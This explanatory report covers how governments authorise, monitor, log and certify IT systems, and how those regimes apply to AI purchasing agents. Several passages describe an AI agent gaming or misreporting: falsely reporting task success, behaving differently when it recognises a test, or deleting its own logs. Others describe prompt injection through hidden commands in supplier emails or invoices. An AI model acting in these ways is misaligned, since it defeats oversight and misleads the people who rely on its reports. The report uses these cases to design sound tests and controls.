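Under the old rules, an agency had to reauthorize each system at least every three years, or sooner after a significant change. Each time, staff wrote a new set of documents, an assessor retested the controls and the official signed a new authorization. John Streufert, then the State Department's chief information security officer, told a House subcommittee in 2010 that the department had spent $133 million over six years on about 95,000 pages of such documents. The documents covered some 150 major systems, and many of the details in them could change within weeks.

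The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and NIST gradually dropped the fixed three-year renewal. According to NIST slides, ongoing authorization satisfied the three-year requirement, so "a separate reauthorization process is not necessary". OMB director Burwell set out the policy in the memo *Enhancing the Security of Federal Information and Information Systems* (November 2013). Agencies were to phase in continuous monitoring by 2017, according to FCW's *NIST updates monitoring authorization process* (2014).

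The official still signs a first ATO after a full assessment, then uses monitoring results to make a series of smaller decisions about whether the risk remains acceptable. Under NIST's guidance on ongoing authorization, the official can make these decisions on a schedule or after an event such as a breach, a newly discovered weakness or a significant change to the system.

The drawback of ongoing authorization is that a system can keep running simply because nobody objects. The three-year renewal was slow and expensive, but it forced a named person to look at the whole system again. If an official's staff collect little evidence, or don't read what they collect, the official may never see a reason to withdraw approval.

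### The monitoring cycle

NIST's main guide to monitoring is *Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (Special Publication 800-137; Dempsey, Chawla and colleagues, 2011). It describes a six-step cycle in which an agency writes a strategy that reflects how much risk it will tolerate, decides what to measure and how often, collects the data, analyses and reports them, responds to the findings, and revises the strategy.

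For a purchasing system, the monitoring data would include the hardware and software in use, their settings, missing patches, user accounts and signs of unusual activity. Tools can gather most of this automatically. Staff have to check other controls themselves, for example by confirming that the recovery plan still works.

The guide tells agencies to check a control more often if it changes frequently, protects a high-impact system or has a known weakness, and to reconsider the schedule when they get new information about threats. It sets no universal timetable, so an agency might compare the purchasing system's accounts with its staff list every day but test the backup site once a year.

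Different people need different amounts of detail. An administrator has to know which server lacks a patch, while the authorizing official has to know whether the risk is still close to what they accepted. Every summary leaves something out, so an official who reads that 98 percent of accounts have the correct permissions could miss that one of the remaining accounts can approve payments.

The agency should decide in advance which findings require action. It can fix the problem, accept the risk, stop the activity that causes it or shift the risk to another organization. This is fairly simple for a missing patch but harder for a purchasing agent. A tool can count the agent's payments, but a person has to judge whether each one made sense.

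### Shared tools for watching agency networks

DHS started the Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM) program in 2012 to give civilian agencies monitoring tools. The tools record what is on an agency's network, how it is configured and who has access. The agency sees the results on its own dashboard, and a summary goes to a federal dashboard.

Such tools make it easier to find out who is running a particular product, as DHS wanted to do with Kaspersky software in 2017. But an inventory is useful only if it is accurate. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, warned early on that the government was "right on the edge of completely wasting the money" unless it made the programme's data more actionable, Defense Daily reported.

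GAO looked at CDM in three agencies in 2020. The agencies said the programme had improved their awareness of their networks, but none had met all its key requirements. The tools did not give an accurate count of the hardware, partly because contractors had not always supplied unique identifiers for the devices. An agency with a wrong count can overlook a machine even if its dashboard data is recent.

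The government now relies more on CDM. According to IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026), agencies that don't report to CDM automatically must tell CISA every seven days which of their systems outsiders can reach. CDM-style inventories could find an agent installed on an office laptop, but an agent on a vendor's servers may appear only as an account or a network connection.

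### Deadlines for fixing flaws that attackers use

In 2021 CISA began publishing a list of software flaws that attackers were known to exploit, and a binding directive gave agencies a deadline for fixing each one. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that agencies had to report their progress, but CISA did not penalize those that were late. CISA said in 2023 that agencies fixed listed flaws nine days faster on average than other flaws. The list probably changed agencies' priorities, though they would have hurried to fix some of these flaws anyway.

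A 2024 break-in at a large civilian agency showed that attackers can exploit a flaw before an agency's deadline to patch it. The developers of GeoServer, a mapping program, disclosed a critical flaw on 30 June. Attackers used it to enter one of the agency's servers on 11 July, four days before CISA put the flaw on its list, and a second server on 24 July. By CISA's account, the agency still had time left under the directive to install the patch when the second intrusion occurred.

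CISA (2026) announced a replacement, Binding Operational Directive 26-04, on 10 June. One reason, according to CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), is that attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks. The deadline now depends on whether attackers are known to use the flaw, whether outsiders can reach the system, whether an attack can run automatically, and whether it would give the attacker total or only partial control. The table condenses the 16 combinations in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*.

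| System and flaw | Attackers known to use it | No known use |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed, automatable, total control | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 3 days |
| Exposed, automatable, partial control | 3 days | 14 days |
| Exposed, not automatable, total control | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 14 days |
| Exposed, not automatable, partial control | 14 days | 60 days |
| Internal, automatable, total control | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 60 days |
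| Internal, automatable, partial control | 14 days | 60 days |
| Internal, not automatable | 14 days | Next major upgrade |

Agencies must start meeting these deadlines by 7 December 2026. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* describes CISA's guidance for the most urgent flaws, under which staff identify a flaw within two hours of its listing, preserve evidence and patch within 24 hours, and report on possible intrusions within 72 hours.

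The directive also forced a change in cloud monitoring. FedRAMP (2026) called the monthly scans "insufficient" and moved its new rules on finding and fixing weaknesses forward by about six months, to the same date in December. Providers that miss it can keep their certificates under a corrective action plan until 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke them. Under the new rules, providers must assume that attackers can automate the use of a flaw unless evidence shows otherwise.

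These rules help with agents to the extent that agents are ordinary software. A coding mistake in an agent product can go on CISA's list, and the vendor can fix it, but no patch removes a language model's general susceptibility to prompt injection.

### The Pentagon's continuous ATO

The Pentagon has gone further than civilian agencies by allowing some software teams to release new versions without a separate approval for each one. In effect, the official approves the team's way of producing software as well as the system itself. A February 2022 memo sets three conditions for this "continuous ATO". The team must monitor its security controls continuously, be able to respond to attacks in real time, and build its software through an approved process that tests each release automatically.

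Continuous approval suits a team that fixes its own code every week, because the team can replace a less safe version without waiting for a new approval. In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a new risk-management process that relies more on automation and constant monitoring. The Pentagon has published much more about the conditions for continuous approval than about its results. A useful test would compare repair times and breaches at teams with continuous approval with those at similar teams that still seek approval for each release.

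The arrangement also depends on the team controlling what it releases. If the team's software calls a commercial model and the vendor replaces that model, the team may never test the most important change unless the official requires it to treat each new model version as a separate release.

### What GAO found at four agencies

GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) examined how the Departments of State, Transportation and Veterans Affairs (VA) and the Small Business Administration (SBA) oversaw their cloud services. The auditors looked at two systems in each agency, one a finished application and the other a platform on which the agency can build its own. They rated three practices:

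- **Continuous monitoring.** The agency has a plan and follows it, reviews the provider's security reports, uses tools to find weaknesses, and collects and reads audit logs.
- **Incident response.** It has procedures for containing an incident, working with the provider and CISA, getting prompt reports from the provider, measuring response times and testing the whole arrangement.
- **Service agreements.** The agreement with the provider says what performance the agency expects, how to measure it and what happens if the provider falls short.

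| Agency | Continuous monitoring | Incident response | Service agreement | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation | Full for both | Full for both | Full for both | 0 |
| State | Application full, platform partial | Application full, platform partial | Full for both | 2 |
| VA | Partial for both | Partial for both | Application partial, platform none | 5 |
| SBA | Partial for both | Partial for both | Platform full, application none | 5 |

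Most agencies had monitoring plans but could not always show that they followed them. VA requires staff to collect audit logs from all its cloud systems, but it gave GAO no evidence that they had collected or reviewed logs for either of the two that GAO examined. SBA had a monitoring plan for its platform but did not show that it used the plan, and nobody had signed the system's security plan. State could not show that it had reviewed the platform provider's reports, and told GAO that the responsible teams had moved in a reorganization.

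Of the 12 recommendations, five concern monitoring, five incident response and two service agreements. Under them, State should review its provider's reports and write down how it and the provider would work together in an incident. VA should read its logs, track response times, test its procedures and set enforceable terms with its providers. SBA should do nearly all of the monitoring for its platform, start using tools to find weaknesses in its application, and complete its incident procedures and service agreements. VA agreed with its recommendations, State neither agreed nor disagreed, and SBA did not comment.

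Eight systems are too few to represent the government, and a missing document does not prove that nobody did the work. But GAO found similar gaps at four other agencies in 2023, and nine of its 35 recommendations from that audit were still open in April 2026. Transportation's results show that an agency can do all of this. The others had mostly failed at routine tasks, such as reading reports that a provider already sends. An agency that struggles with those tasks will find it even harder to supervise an AI agent.

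### An intrusion twice ruled a false alarm

Agencies use the Homeland Security Information Network to share unclassified but sensitive information, including plans for protecting large events. In May 2026 it was supporting security for the World Cup. DiMolfetta (2026), in *DHS network intrusion was twice ruled a false positive before breach confirmed*, reported that monitoring had detected suspicious activity weeks before DHS recognized a breach.

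The first alerts about the DHS intrusion came on 15 May. Analysts reviewed the activity twice and both times judged it a false positive. DHS declared a breach on 4 June. By then the intruders had altered files on the servers, installed back doors, stolen files containing credentials and deleted logs, according to TechRadar's *Hackers breached DHS after alarms were twice ruled 'false positives'*.

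DHS describes the network as a "legacy" environment and says there is no sign that the intruders reached classified systems. Senator Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, responded that the unclassified information is still highly sensitive. When TechRadar published its account, investigators did not know who the intruders were or whether they had copied anything, and the deleted logs made both questions harder to answer. GAO is now examining the case. *Watchdog to examine summertime hack of DHS information network, other incidents* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites a person familiar with the review who says GAO may criticize DHS for telling Congress late.

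TechRadar reported that DHS and CISA had lost many staff over the previous year. The losses may have contributed to the mistake, but nobody has shown that they caused it. Analysts also have to dismiss many alerts, because most unusual activity is harmless. The intruders ran their code through a legitimate web-server program, which could have made the activity look normal.

In the 2024 break-in, the agency's response failed at an earlier point. A security tool raised an alert on 15 July, four days after the attackers got in, but nobody at the agency saw it. Staff did not respond until new alerts came on 31 July. More sensors would not have helped much in either case, because the agencies already had the evidence they needed.

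### How long a fault can do damage

The time during which a fault or an intruder can do damage has three parts:

*exposure time = time to detect + time to decide + time to act*

In the 2024 case, the intrusion went undetected for 20 days, and the agency contained it about a day later. At Homeland Security, the tools raised an alert by 15 May, and people took another 20 days to decide that it was real. Faster scanning would have shortened only the first delay.

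Exposure time matters for an AI agent because the agent can do a lot in that time. Suppose a group of purchasing agents takes 3,000 actions an hour, day and night, and after a change of model one action in 100 is wrong. With monthly checks, a fault that begins at a random time runs for an average of 15 days before the next check, and 30 at most. The other times in the table are also assumptions.

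| Monitoring | Detect | Decide | Act | Actions taken | Wrong actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly check | 15 days | 2 days | 3 days | 1,440,000 | 14,400 |
| Live alert at night, no one on duty | 5 minutes | 12 hours | 1 minute | 36,300 | 363 |
| Live alert, analyst on duty | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 minute | 1,800 | 18 |
| Automatic pause | 5 minutes | None | 1 minute | 300 | 3 |

The first row overstates how well monthly scans work, because they look for known software flaws and would probably not notice a wrong payment. In the second row, an agency has bought a live monitoring tool but has nobody to answer its alerts at night. Nearly all of the 363 wrong actions happen after the alert is sent and before anyone reads it.

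False alarms make it disruptive to pause the agents automatically. These agents take 72,000 actions a day. If the monitor wrongly flags one normal action in 1,000, it produces 72 false alarms daily. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each would need 12 hours to check them. On most days the analyst would find no real problem, and could easily come to expect the next alarm to be false too. If each alarm also stopped the agents, the purchasing office's work would stop several times an hour.

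An agency can reduce the problem by pausing the agents only after a cluster of alarms, or after a single alarm about something serious, such as a payment to a new bank account. It can also reduce the harm from each wrong action by limiting what the agents may do without a person's approval. The number of wrong actions is a poor measure of harm, because one false payment could cost millions while a thousand mistaken address lookups may cost almost nothing.

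### What to record when an agent is acting

In May 2026, OMB replaced the logging rules it had issued in 2021 after the SolarWinds attack. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) cites GAO's finding that 20 of 23 agencies missed an August 2023 deadline to reach the required level of logging. OMB concluded that storing vast quantities of logs "without clear utility" was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies.

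OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026) tells agencies to prioritize watching network activity in real time and keeping enough evidence to investigate afterwards. Logs must show who the user was, what traffic crossed the network and when someone changed privileges or infrastructure, according to PubKGroup. Agencies must keep the logs searchable for six months and retrievable for 12. The memo also covers systems that companies run for an agency.

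The timing drew criticism because OMB withdrew the old rules immediately but gave CISA 90 days to design a model logging system and agencies another 90 days to update their plans. One analyst questioned in CyberScoop how much harm the gap might do, while another observer praised the new memo.

An agent complicates even the first item on that list. If it works through an employee's account, the log will show the employee as the user, and investigators can't tell which of them approved a payment. The agent therefore needs an identity of its own. To reconstruct what it did, an agency would also need to record:

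- the person or program that assigned the task, and any other agents that took over part of it
- the version of the model, its instructions, and the tools and permissions it had at the time
- the emails, documents and web pages it read before it acted
- each action it took through a tool, and what changed as a result
- each approval, refusal and alert, with the name of whoever dismissed the alert and the reason

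The third item distinguishes an agent's log from that of an ordinary program. If a supplier's email contained a hidden command, the payment record would look normal, and investigators would need the email to explain the payment. A model may also generate an explanation for a payment, but investigators should treat it as a clue, since it may not match what produced the action.

Recording everything could bring back the problem that led OMB to withdraw the 2021 rules. The agents in the example would take about 13 million actions in six months, and copies of everything they read would contain much personal and commercial information. An agency might keep full records for payments and permission changes, and only brief ones for lookups. But an agent may pick up a hidden command during a harmless lookup and act on it later, so the agency would have to keep the material the agent used for any serious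 action, even if that material seemed routine at the time.

Agencies also have to protect logs from being deleted or altered during the events they record. After the 2024 break-in, CISA advised keeping logs in a central place separate from the systems they cover. The intruders at Homeland Security deleted logs, and an agent with enough access could do the same, so neither the agent nor its account should be able to change the agent's records. If the agent runs on a vendor's servers, the contract has to give the agency a right to the logs. VA officials told GAO that they could not hand over some incident response documentation because the provider owned and operated the systems.

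## Certifying the agent itself

A FedRAMP certificate covers the cloud service that an agent runs on. To certify the agent as well, a government would need evidence about the limits around it, such as its permissions and logs, and about how it handles the tasks and messages it receives. NIST is adapting its security controls to set those limits. Evidence about the agent's behavior has to come from tests, which are much less developed.

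### NIST's control overlays

An overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to one kind of technology or work. Its writers can add, change or remove controls and fill in values the catalogue leaves open, such as how often to scan for weaknesses. NIST expects AI systems to need largely the same controls as other software, as Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) explained in *New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Project*.

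NIST proposes that an organization describe its use of AI, assess the risks, choose and tailor controls, and compare them with the controls it already has. Pillitteri and Vassilev use the example of model poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model to plant a hidden flaw. The relevant controls include least privilege, change control and integrity checks. An agency that compared these with its existing controls might find that it restricts who can alter its payment software but not who can alter the model's files.

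NIST plans overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. *COSAiS Use Cases* describes an agent system as one that can decide and act "with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals". The use case for groups of agents adds coordination, so it would cover the Five Eyes scenario in which other agents rely on a procurement agent's output without checking it.

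The agent overlays are far from finished. NIST aimed to publish its first draft overlay early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026, NIST (2026) released only an annotated outline of the predictive AI volume. It put the agent volume last in the series and planned to finish all the volumes in 2027, "pending available resources". The outline was still the newest draft on the project's page on 20 October, when NIST renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The name follows an executive order that tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

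The January outline covers software that predicts equipment failures and screens job applicants, but some of its sample controls would suit agents too:

- *Least privilege* applies to services and models as well as people. The draft already mentions AI agents here, and suggests that automated services have identities they do not share.
- *Impact analyses* examine a change before it happens. The draft extends them to model behaviour because "minor configuration changes could significantly alter" it.
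- *Quality metrics* keep a model out of use until it reaches a standard that the organization has set.

The last of these comes closest to certifying conduct, but it leaves each agency to choose the measure and the pass mark. Another sample control shows why NIST can't simply copy the predictive overlay. The control suggests checking incoming data for commands, much as websites check for SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a form. That can work for sensor readings, which have a fixed format, but an agent reads ordinary prose, in which a malicious request may look just like a legitimate one.

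Agencies can limit what agents do without waiting for the overlay. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organizations to isolate agents, oversee them and tightly control their access, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. NIST is running a blog series on how systems should identify and authorize agents, including Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

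### Building a test of conduct

To test the purchasing agent, an assessor first needs a set of tasks. Past purchases are a good source, once staff have removed personal and confidential details. Routine purchases should appear in about the same proportions as in the office's real work. The assessor would add extra examples of rare but serious cases, such as a duplicate invoice or a supplier that suddenly changes its bank account. Each task needs an agreed correct outcome, which will sometimes be to stop and ask a person.

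The agent also needs a test environment. The assessor can build copies of the email, contract and payment systems that hold no real money, and reset them after each trial. The assessor should compare the payment records before and after each trial, because an agent may wrongly report success in its final message. The assessor should also check the steps in between, and fail an agent that reads personnel files it had no reason to open, even if it then pays the right supplier.

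The pass mark should set a separate limit for each type of mistake. An agency might tolerate a misfiled invoice in one task out of 200 but no payment to an unapproved account. With a single average score, an agent could make such a payment and still pass because it had filed hundreds of invoices correctly.

Finally, the assessor adds hostile inputs, such as an invoice with a hidden instruction to change the payee. On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on AI systems, with a focus on agents (comments are due by 18 December). The January outline links its sample controls to attacks in the catalogue's previous edition, so assessors could eventually work from a shared list of attacks and the controls meant to stop them. Assessors should also record whether the agent finished the legitimate part of each task, since an agent could resist every attack by refusing every invoice.

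### What existing benchmarks leave out

An agency might hope to use a published benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a scoring method, instead of building its own test. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, examined whether any existing one would be good enough. From research on public administration they derived criteria for a useful benchmark:

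- It tests connected steps of a process, where later steps depend on earlier ones.
- Its tasks and data are realistic, and together they represent the whole job.
- The tasks occur in public offices or face the same legal and procedural demands.
- It reports what the agent costs to run.
- It reports fairness, for example whether the agent works equally well for different groups of people.

The researchers collected more than 1,300 papers through a keyword search and had a language model label them against the criteria. No benchmark met all of the criteria. Only eight tested a connected process specific to the public sector, in fields such as court administration, logistics and security. Of the papers, 20.7 percent reported cost figures, 1.9 percent reported fairness figures, and one reported both.

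To check the model's labels, two researchers read each of 54 papers. The model labelled 27 percent of the papers as covering a connected process, compared with 9 percent for the researchers. This makes the overall result more convincing, because a model that applies a criterion loosely is unlikely to miss a benchmark that meets it. But the model applied the criterion for public-sector relevance more strictly than the researchers did, so it could have missed a few relevant benchmarks. The search also could not find tests that companies or agencies keep private.

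A benchmark can still be useful if it fails some of these criteria. An official worried about false payments, for example, may not mind that a test leaves out running costs. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest using the criteria to judge how informative a score is about a particular use, and treating each unmet criterion as a limit on the conclusions the score can support. A more serious problem for security is that a benchmark could meet every criterion without including any hostile emails, because the researchers left out robustness, which papers defined in too many ways.

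### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent completes every trial in a test without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure may not show up in a short test. If the agent fails each task independently with probability *p*, its chance of completing *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

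*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n*

The table applies this to an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The agent's true failure rate may be much lower than the bound. But an agent that fails once in 500 tasks has about a 55 percent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, and would then make around 20 mistakes a day. A test with one failure can still support the same 1 percent limit, but the failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the assessor would need roughly 475 trials instead of 300.

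The agency also has to know how many times the vendor has attempted the test. An agent that fails 1 percent of tasks has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, but if it makes 14 attempts, it has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. A certificate that reports only the successful attempt would be misleading. The danger is greater where the vendor chooses and pays the assessor, as under FedRAMP.

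If each trial takes a minute, an assessor running 100 copies of the agent at once can finish 30,000 trials in five hours. Writing enough different tasks and agreeing on the right answers is much harder. Three hundred versions of one invoice with the amounts changed are not 300 independent trials, because a flaw that affects one version will probably affect most of them.

The bound also assumes that future tasks resemble the trials, but attackers will try to make them differ. If a hidden command works on one attempt in 1,000, an attacker who sends 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better. For hostile inputs, the assessor therefore has to measure both how often a fixed set of attacks succeeds and how long a skilled team needs to find a working attack.

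### Why a pass may not carry over

An agent can do well in a large, careful test and still fail in use, most obviously because the real work differs from the test cases. A test built from one department's purchases may contain no emergency orders or invoices in other languages. An agent can also fail in the steps around a decision. For example, it could correctly judge that an invoice is valid but pay it twice because the payment system is slow to confirm. According to Rystrøm and colleagues, reviews of failed government algorithms, including those in the Dutch benefits scandal and Michigan's MIDAS unemployment system, often conclude that officials focused on the decision and neglected what came before and after it.

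The agent may also change, for instance when a vendor adds a new model under an existing certificate, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. A new tool or a rewritten instruction can matter as much as a new model. In its January outline, NIST recommends repeating vulnerability scans after significant changes to a model, and an agency could apply the same rule to tests of the agent's conduct. Automation makes repeating these tests affordable, but once a vendor has seen the tasks, it can train its next model on them. The assessor therefore has to keep some tasks secret and replace them over time.

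Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, as the Five Eyes agencies have warned. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because the company had programmed them to detect the test conditions. A language model could similarly learn to behave differently during tests, without anyone intending it, if its training rewarded good behaviour mainly in situations that look like tests. It could recognize a test from invented company names, an unusually tidy mailbox or a payment system with no other users.

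Statistical evidence from testing would be much weaker if the agent could recognize tests. Suppose an agent recognizes 90 percent of 300 trials as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only the other 30 provide evidence about its normal conduct, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 percent to about 10 percent. The assessor does not know which 30 they are, and more trials of the same kind would lower the bound only slowly.

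Assessors can test the agent on real, recent records and search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, though finding none proves little. They can also have the agent propose actions on live work while staff do the job, then compare its proposals with what the staff did. The inputs are genuine, but the agent's proposed actions, such as payments, are never carried out, so the comparison can't show how it would handle the consequences.

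### A score for each deployment

Since the same agent can be safe in one office and dangerous in another, a government could certify a particular use of it instead of the product. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes an AI Deployment Authorisation Score, which treats a deployment as a combination of six things:

*S = (M, D, A, H, C, U)*

For the purchasing agent, *M* is the model, *D* the data it learned from and works with, *A* the actions it can take, *H* people's role in its decisions, *C* the means of controlling it and shutting it down, and *U* the work it does. An assessor scores the deployment from 0 to 100 on each of five dimensions: risk, alignment with human goals and rules, effects on third parties (which Saparning calls externality), control, and auditability. Under the standard rule for high-risk uses, every score has to reach a minimum set by the regulator.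 If that minimum is 70, an agent that scores 40 on control, for example because it has no off switch, fails even if it scores 90 on everything else.

A deployment that passes gets a digitally signed certificate with an expiry date and any conditions, such as human approval of certain actions. The regulator can revoke it after an incident or if the system changes beyond its approved scope. Changing the model changes *M*, so this approach would at least raise the question that FedRAMP's rules on adding models don't address.

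An ATO already has most of these features, so the main addition is a certificate that other software can read. An agency's payment system could check it before each transaction and refuse an agent whose certificate had lapsed.

However, Saparning's scoring rule conflicts with his definitions. He defines risk as the expected probability and severity of harm, and externality as the size of the effects on third parties, yet the rule requires both scores to be *at least* the minimum. Under a literal reading, an agent could fail with a risk score of 60, then pass if it became more dangerous and scored 80. He presumably means that a high score indicates low risk, since he also writes of risk scores degrading below the threshold. The definitions would need to be corrected to reflect this before any regulator could use them.

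The scale would be easy to reverse, but assessors would still struggle to decide what evidence earns a 70 for control, because the shortage of suitable benchmarks leaves them little to base the numbers on. The proposal stores a cryptographic fingerprint of each piece of evidence, which reveals later tampering but not whether the evidence was good in the first place. In the GCC High case, a fingerprint could have proved that nobody had altered Microsoft's diagrams, but the reviewers had complained that the diagrams lacked detail.

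Saparning expects insurers to do much of the enforcement by refusing to cover deployments without a certificate. That would put much more pressure on vendors than on US agencies, because the federal government generally bears its own losses. Insurers may still help decide what to measure. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the subject, suggests recording the maximum value and speed of the transactions an agent can make, the sensitivity of the records it can reach, and how long its errors take to detect and reverse. An authorizing official could check those figures more easily than a general risk score.

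### A certificate for each task

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should decide whether an AI agent may use a person's account, at that person's request, on a commercial platform such as a shopping site or social network. If the platform can refuse any agent, users and developers have less reason to invest in agents that work with it. If users can bring in any agent, the developer doesn't bear all the harm to others and will spend too little on safety. Zhang and Xu propose that once an agent has met a certification standard, a platform should lose the right to refuse it merely for being automated.

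One proposal would make certification task-specific, so that permission to compare products does not include permission to pay for them. The requirements would become stricter as an agent moves from handling information to taking action, and stricter again if the action is irreversible or could seriously harm someone. The agent would also have to stay within the user's authority, collect only the data it needs, keep reliable logs and stop when the user withdraws permission.

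The agency could require 300 clean trials before a purchasing agent looks up suppliers and 30,000 before it approves payments, which would concentrate testing where mistakes would do the most harm. A vendor could also sell a lookup agent without first proving that it can approve payments safely.

In Zhang and Xu's model, a certifier measures an agent's risk with some error, so requiring more confidence makes the effective standard stricter. Suppose the limit is a 1 percent failure rate and the measurement error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. To have a 95 percent chance of passing, an agent needs a true failure rate of about 0.67 percent or less. An agent at 0.8 percent would not qualify under their rule, even though it is within the limit. Zhang and Xu recommend appeals for agents wrongly refused, and monitoring and suspension for unsafe agents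 that are certified.

The model is less helpful about what makes an agent safe. It uses a single variable for a developer's investment in both capability and compliance, and risk in the model always falls as that investment rises. In practice, a developer could increase the harm an agent could do by spending heavily on making it more capable and little on limiting it. The authors acknowledge that their simulations cannot separate the two effects and describe the numbers as illustrations.

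A government would also have to change the legal effect of the certificate. An agency that runs its own payment system is both the user and the platform, so no outside owner can stop it from using an agent. The conflict could still arise between agencies, for example if a department's agent needed to use the Treasury's payment systems. But a certificate that took away the right to refuse would leave the authorizing official responsible for someone else's decision. The certificate could instead serve as evidence for the official, as a FedRAMP certificate does.

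Certifying an agent for each task separately can also miss dangers that arise when it combines tasks. An agent might pass one test for reading suppliers' emails and another for making payments from approved orders. If it does both jobs, a command hidden in an email could lead to a payment, a risk neither test would have covered. Ten tasks make 45 possible pairs, so an agency could not realistically test every combination thoroughly. It would have to either test the dangerous ones, especially those that let an agent both read outsiders' messages and spend money, or give those tasks to separate agents and check what passes between them.

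## Tiered authorization by task, access and autonomy

Under tiered authorization, a government decides separately about each kind of work an AI agent might do. It might let an agent look up benefit rules freely, require a person's approval before the agent changes a claimant's record, and bar it from the payment system. Canada has sorted automated decisions into four levels since 2019, and the United States applies extra safeguards to one category of AI use. Both countries' rules mainly address software that helps decide people's cases, so they only partly cover what an agent can access and do inside a computer system.

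### How to assign a tier

An office that pays disability benefits has to ask how much harm an AI agent's error could do and whether anyone could undo it. An agent that quotes an outdated rule to an officer wastes some time, but one that wrongly stops a payment may leave a family unable to pay the rent. Staff can correct a draft before it leaves the office and can sometimes recover an overpayment, but they can't take back a medical file that an agent has emailed to a stranger.

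The tier also depends on which data and systems the agent can reach, because an attacker who takes over the agent can use all of its access, whatever its assigned task. It depends on autonomy too, because an officer who asks an agent a question has a chance to spot a mistake in the answer, but doesn't have that chance when the agent works through a queue overnight.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners recommend grading each action by its potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Likelihood is hard to estimate for a new agent because the office has no record of its performance. The office can start by assuming that errors will be common and relax the conditions as it gathers evidence.

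The office then has to combine these judgements. It can use the worst one, as US agencies do when they grade a system's impact level, so that a single serious danger puts an action in a strict tier. It can also add up points, as Canada does, but then low scores on other questions can hide that danger.

### Canada's four impact levels

The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that make or help make administrative decisions, meaning decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It applies to all such systems, with or without AI, that departments have developed or bought since April 2020.

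Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers systems that give an officer a summary, score or recommendation about a client, even when the officer makes the final decision. It also covers pilots whose output affects real clients. It does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, the armed forces, national security systems, or clerical tasks such as checking that every field of a form is filled in.

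Before using a system, a department has to complete a questionnaire and publish the results. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. Questions about data can add 55 points and questions about the decision's effects 52. The rest concern the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. The basic calculation is:

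*score = risk points ÷ 169*

A department that earns at least 80 percent of the points for reducing risk can deduct 15 percent from its risk points. The final score determines the level. The table combines the current score ranges with the main requirements in the 2023 version of the directive.

| Level | Expected effects | Score | Outside expert review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
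| I | Little or none, brief | 0–25% | None | System may decide | None |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible | 26–50% | At least one expert | System may decide | None |
| III | High, hard to reverse | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person | Head of the department |
| IV | Very high, irreversible | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Suppose a benefits system has 90 risk points, a score of 53 percent, which puts it in Level III. If the department has 61 points for reducing risk, just under the 80 percent threshold, a person must make each final decision. One more point on the questionnaire would let the department cut its risk points to 76.5. The score would then fall to 45 percent and the system would move to Level II, where it may decide cases without a person.

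Because the points are added up, a system with the maximum score for harmful effects and no other points would also score only 31 percent and land in Level II. Such a system is unlikely to exist, because harmful decisions usually involve sensitive data, but the example shows how the total can understate one severe risk. The instructions also require departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the right one, so a department that knows less about a system's risks can get a lower score. Departments have to repeat the assessment before the system goes live, which gives them a chance to correct those answers.

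The directive also requires departments to document the system's decisions, monitor the results and update the assessment when the system's functions or scope change. At Level II and above, outside experts review the system before it goes live. Under Government of Canada (2025) guidance, this review covers the impact assessment and its supporting documents, so an expert could challenge a low score.

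The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments also record complaints, unexpected effects and each time a person overrides the system. It would have required a senior official's approval at the two lower levels. According to the government's *Progress on AI in government*, amendments in June 2025 strengthened testing, monitoring and senior officials' accountability.

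A record of overrides would be especially useful for overseeing agents. If officers normally reject 2 percent of an agent's drafts and then start rejecting 10 percent, something has changed, perhaps the model. The department can investigate before a claimant has to appeal.

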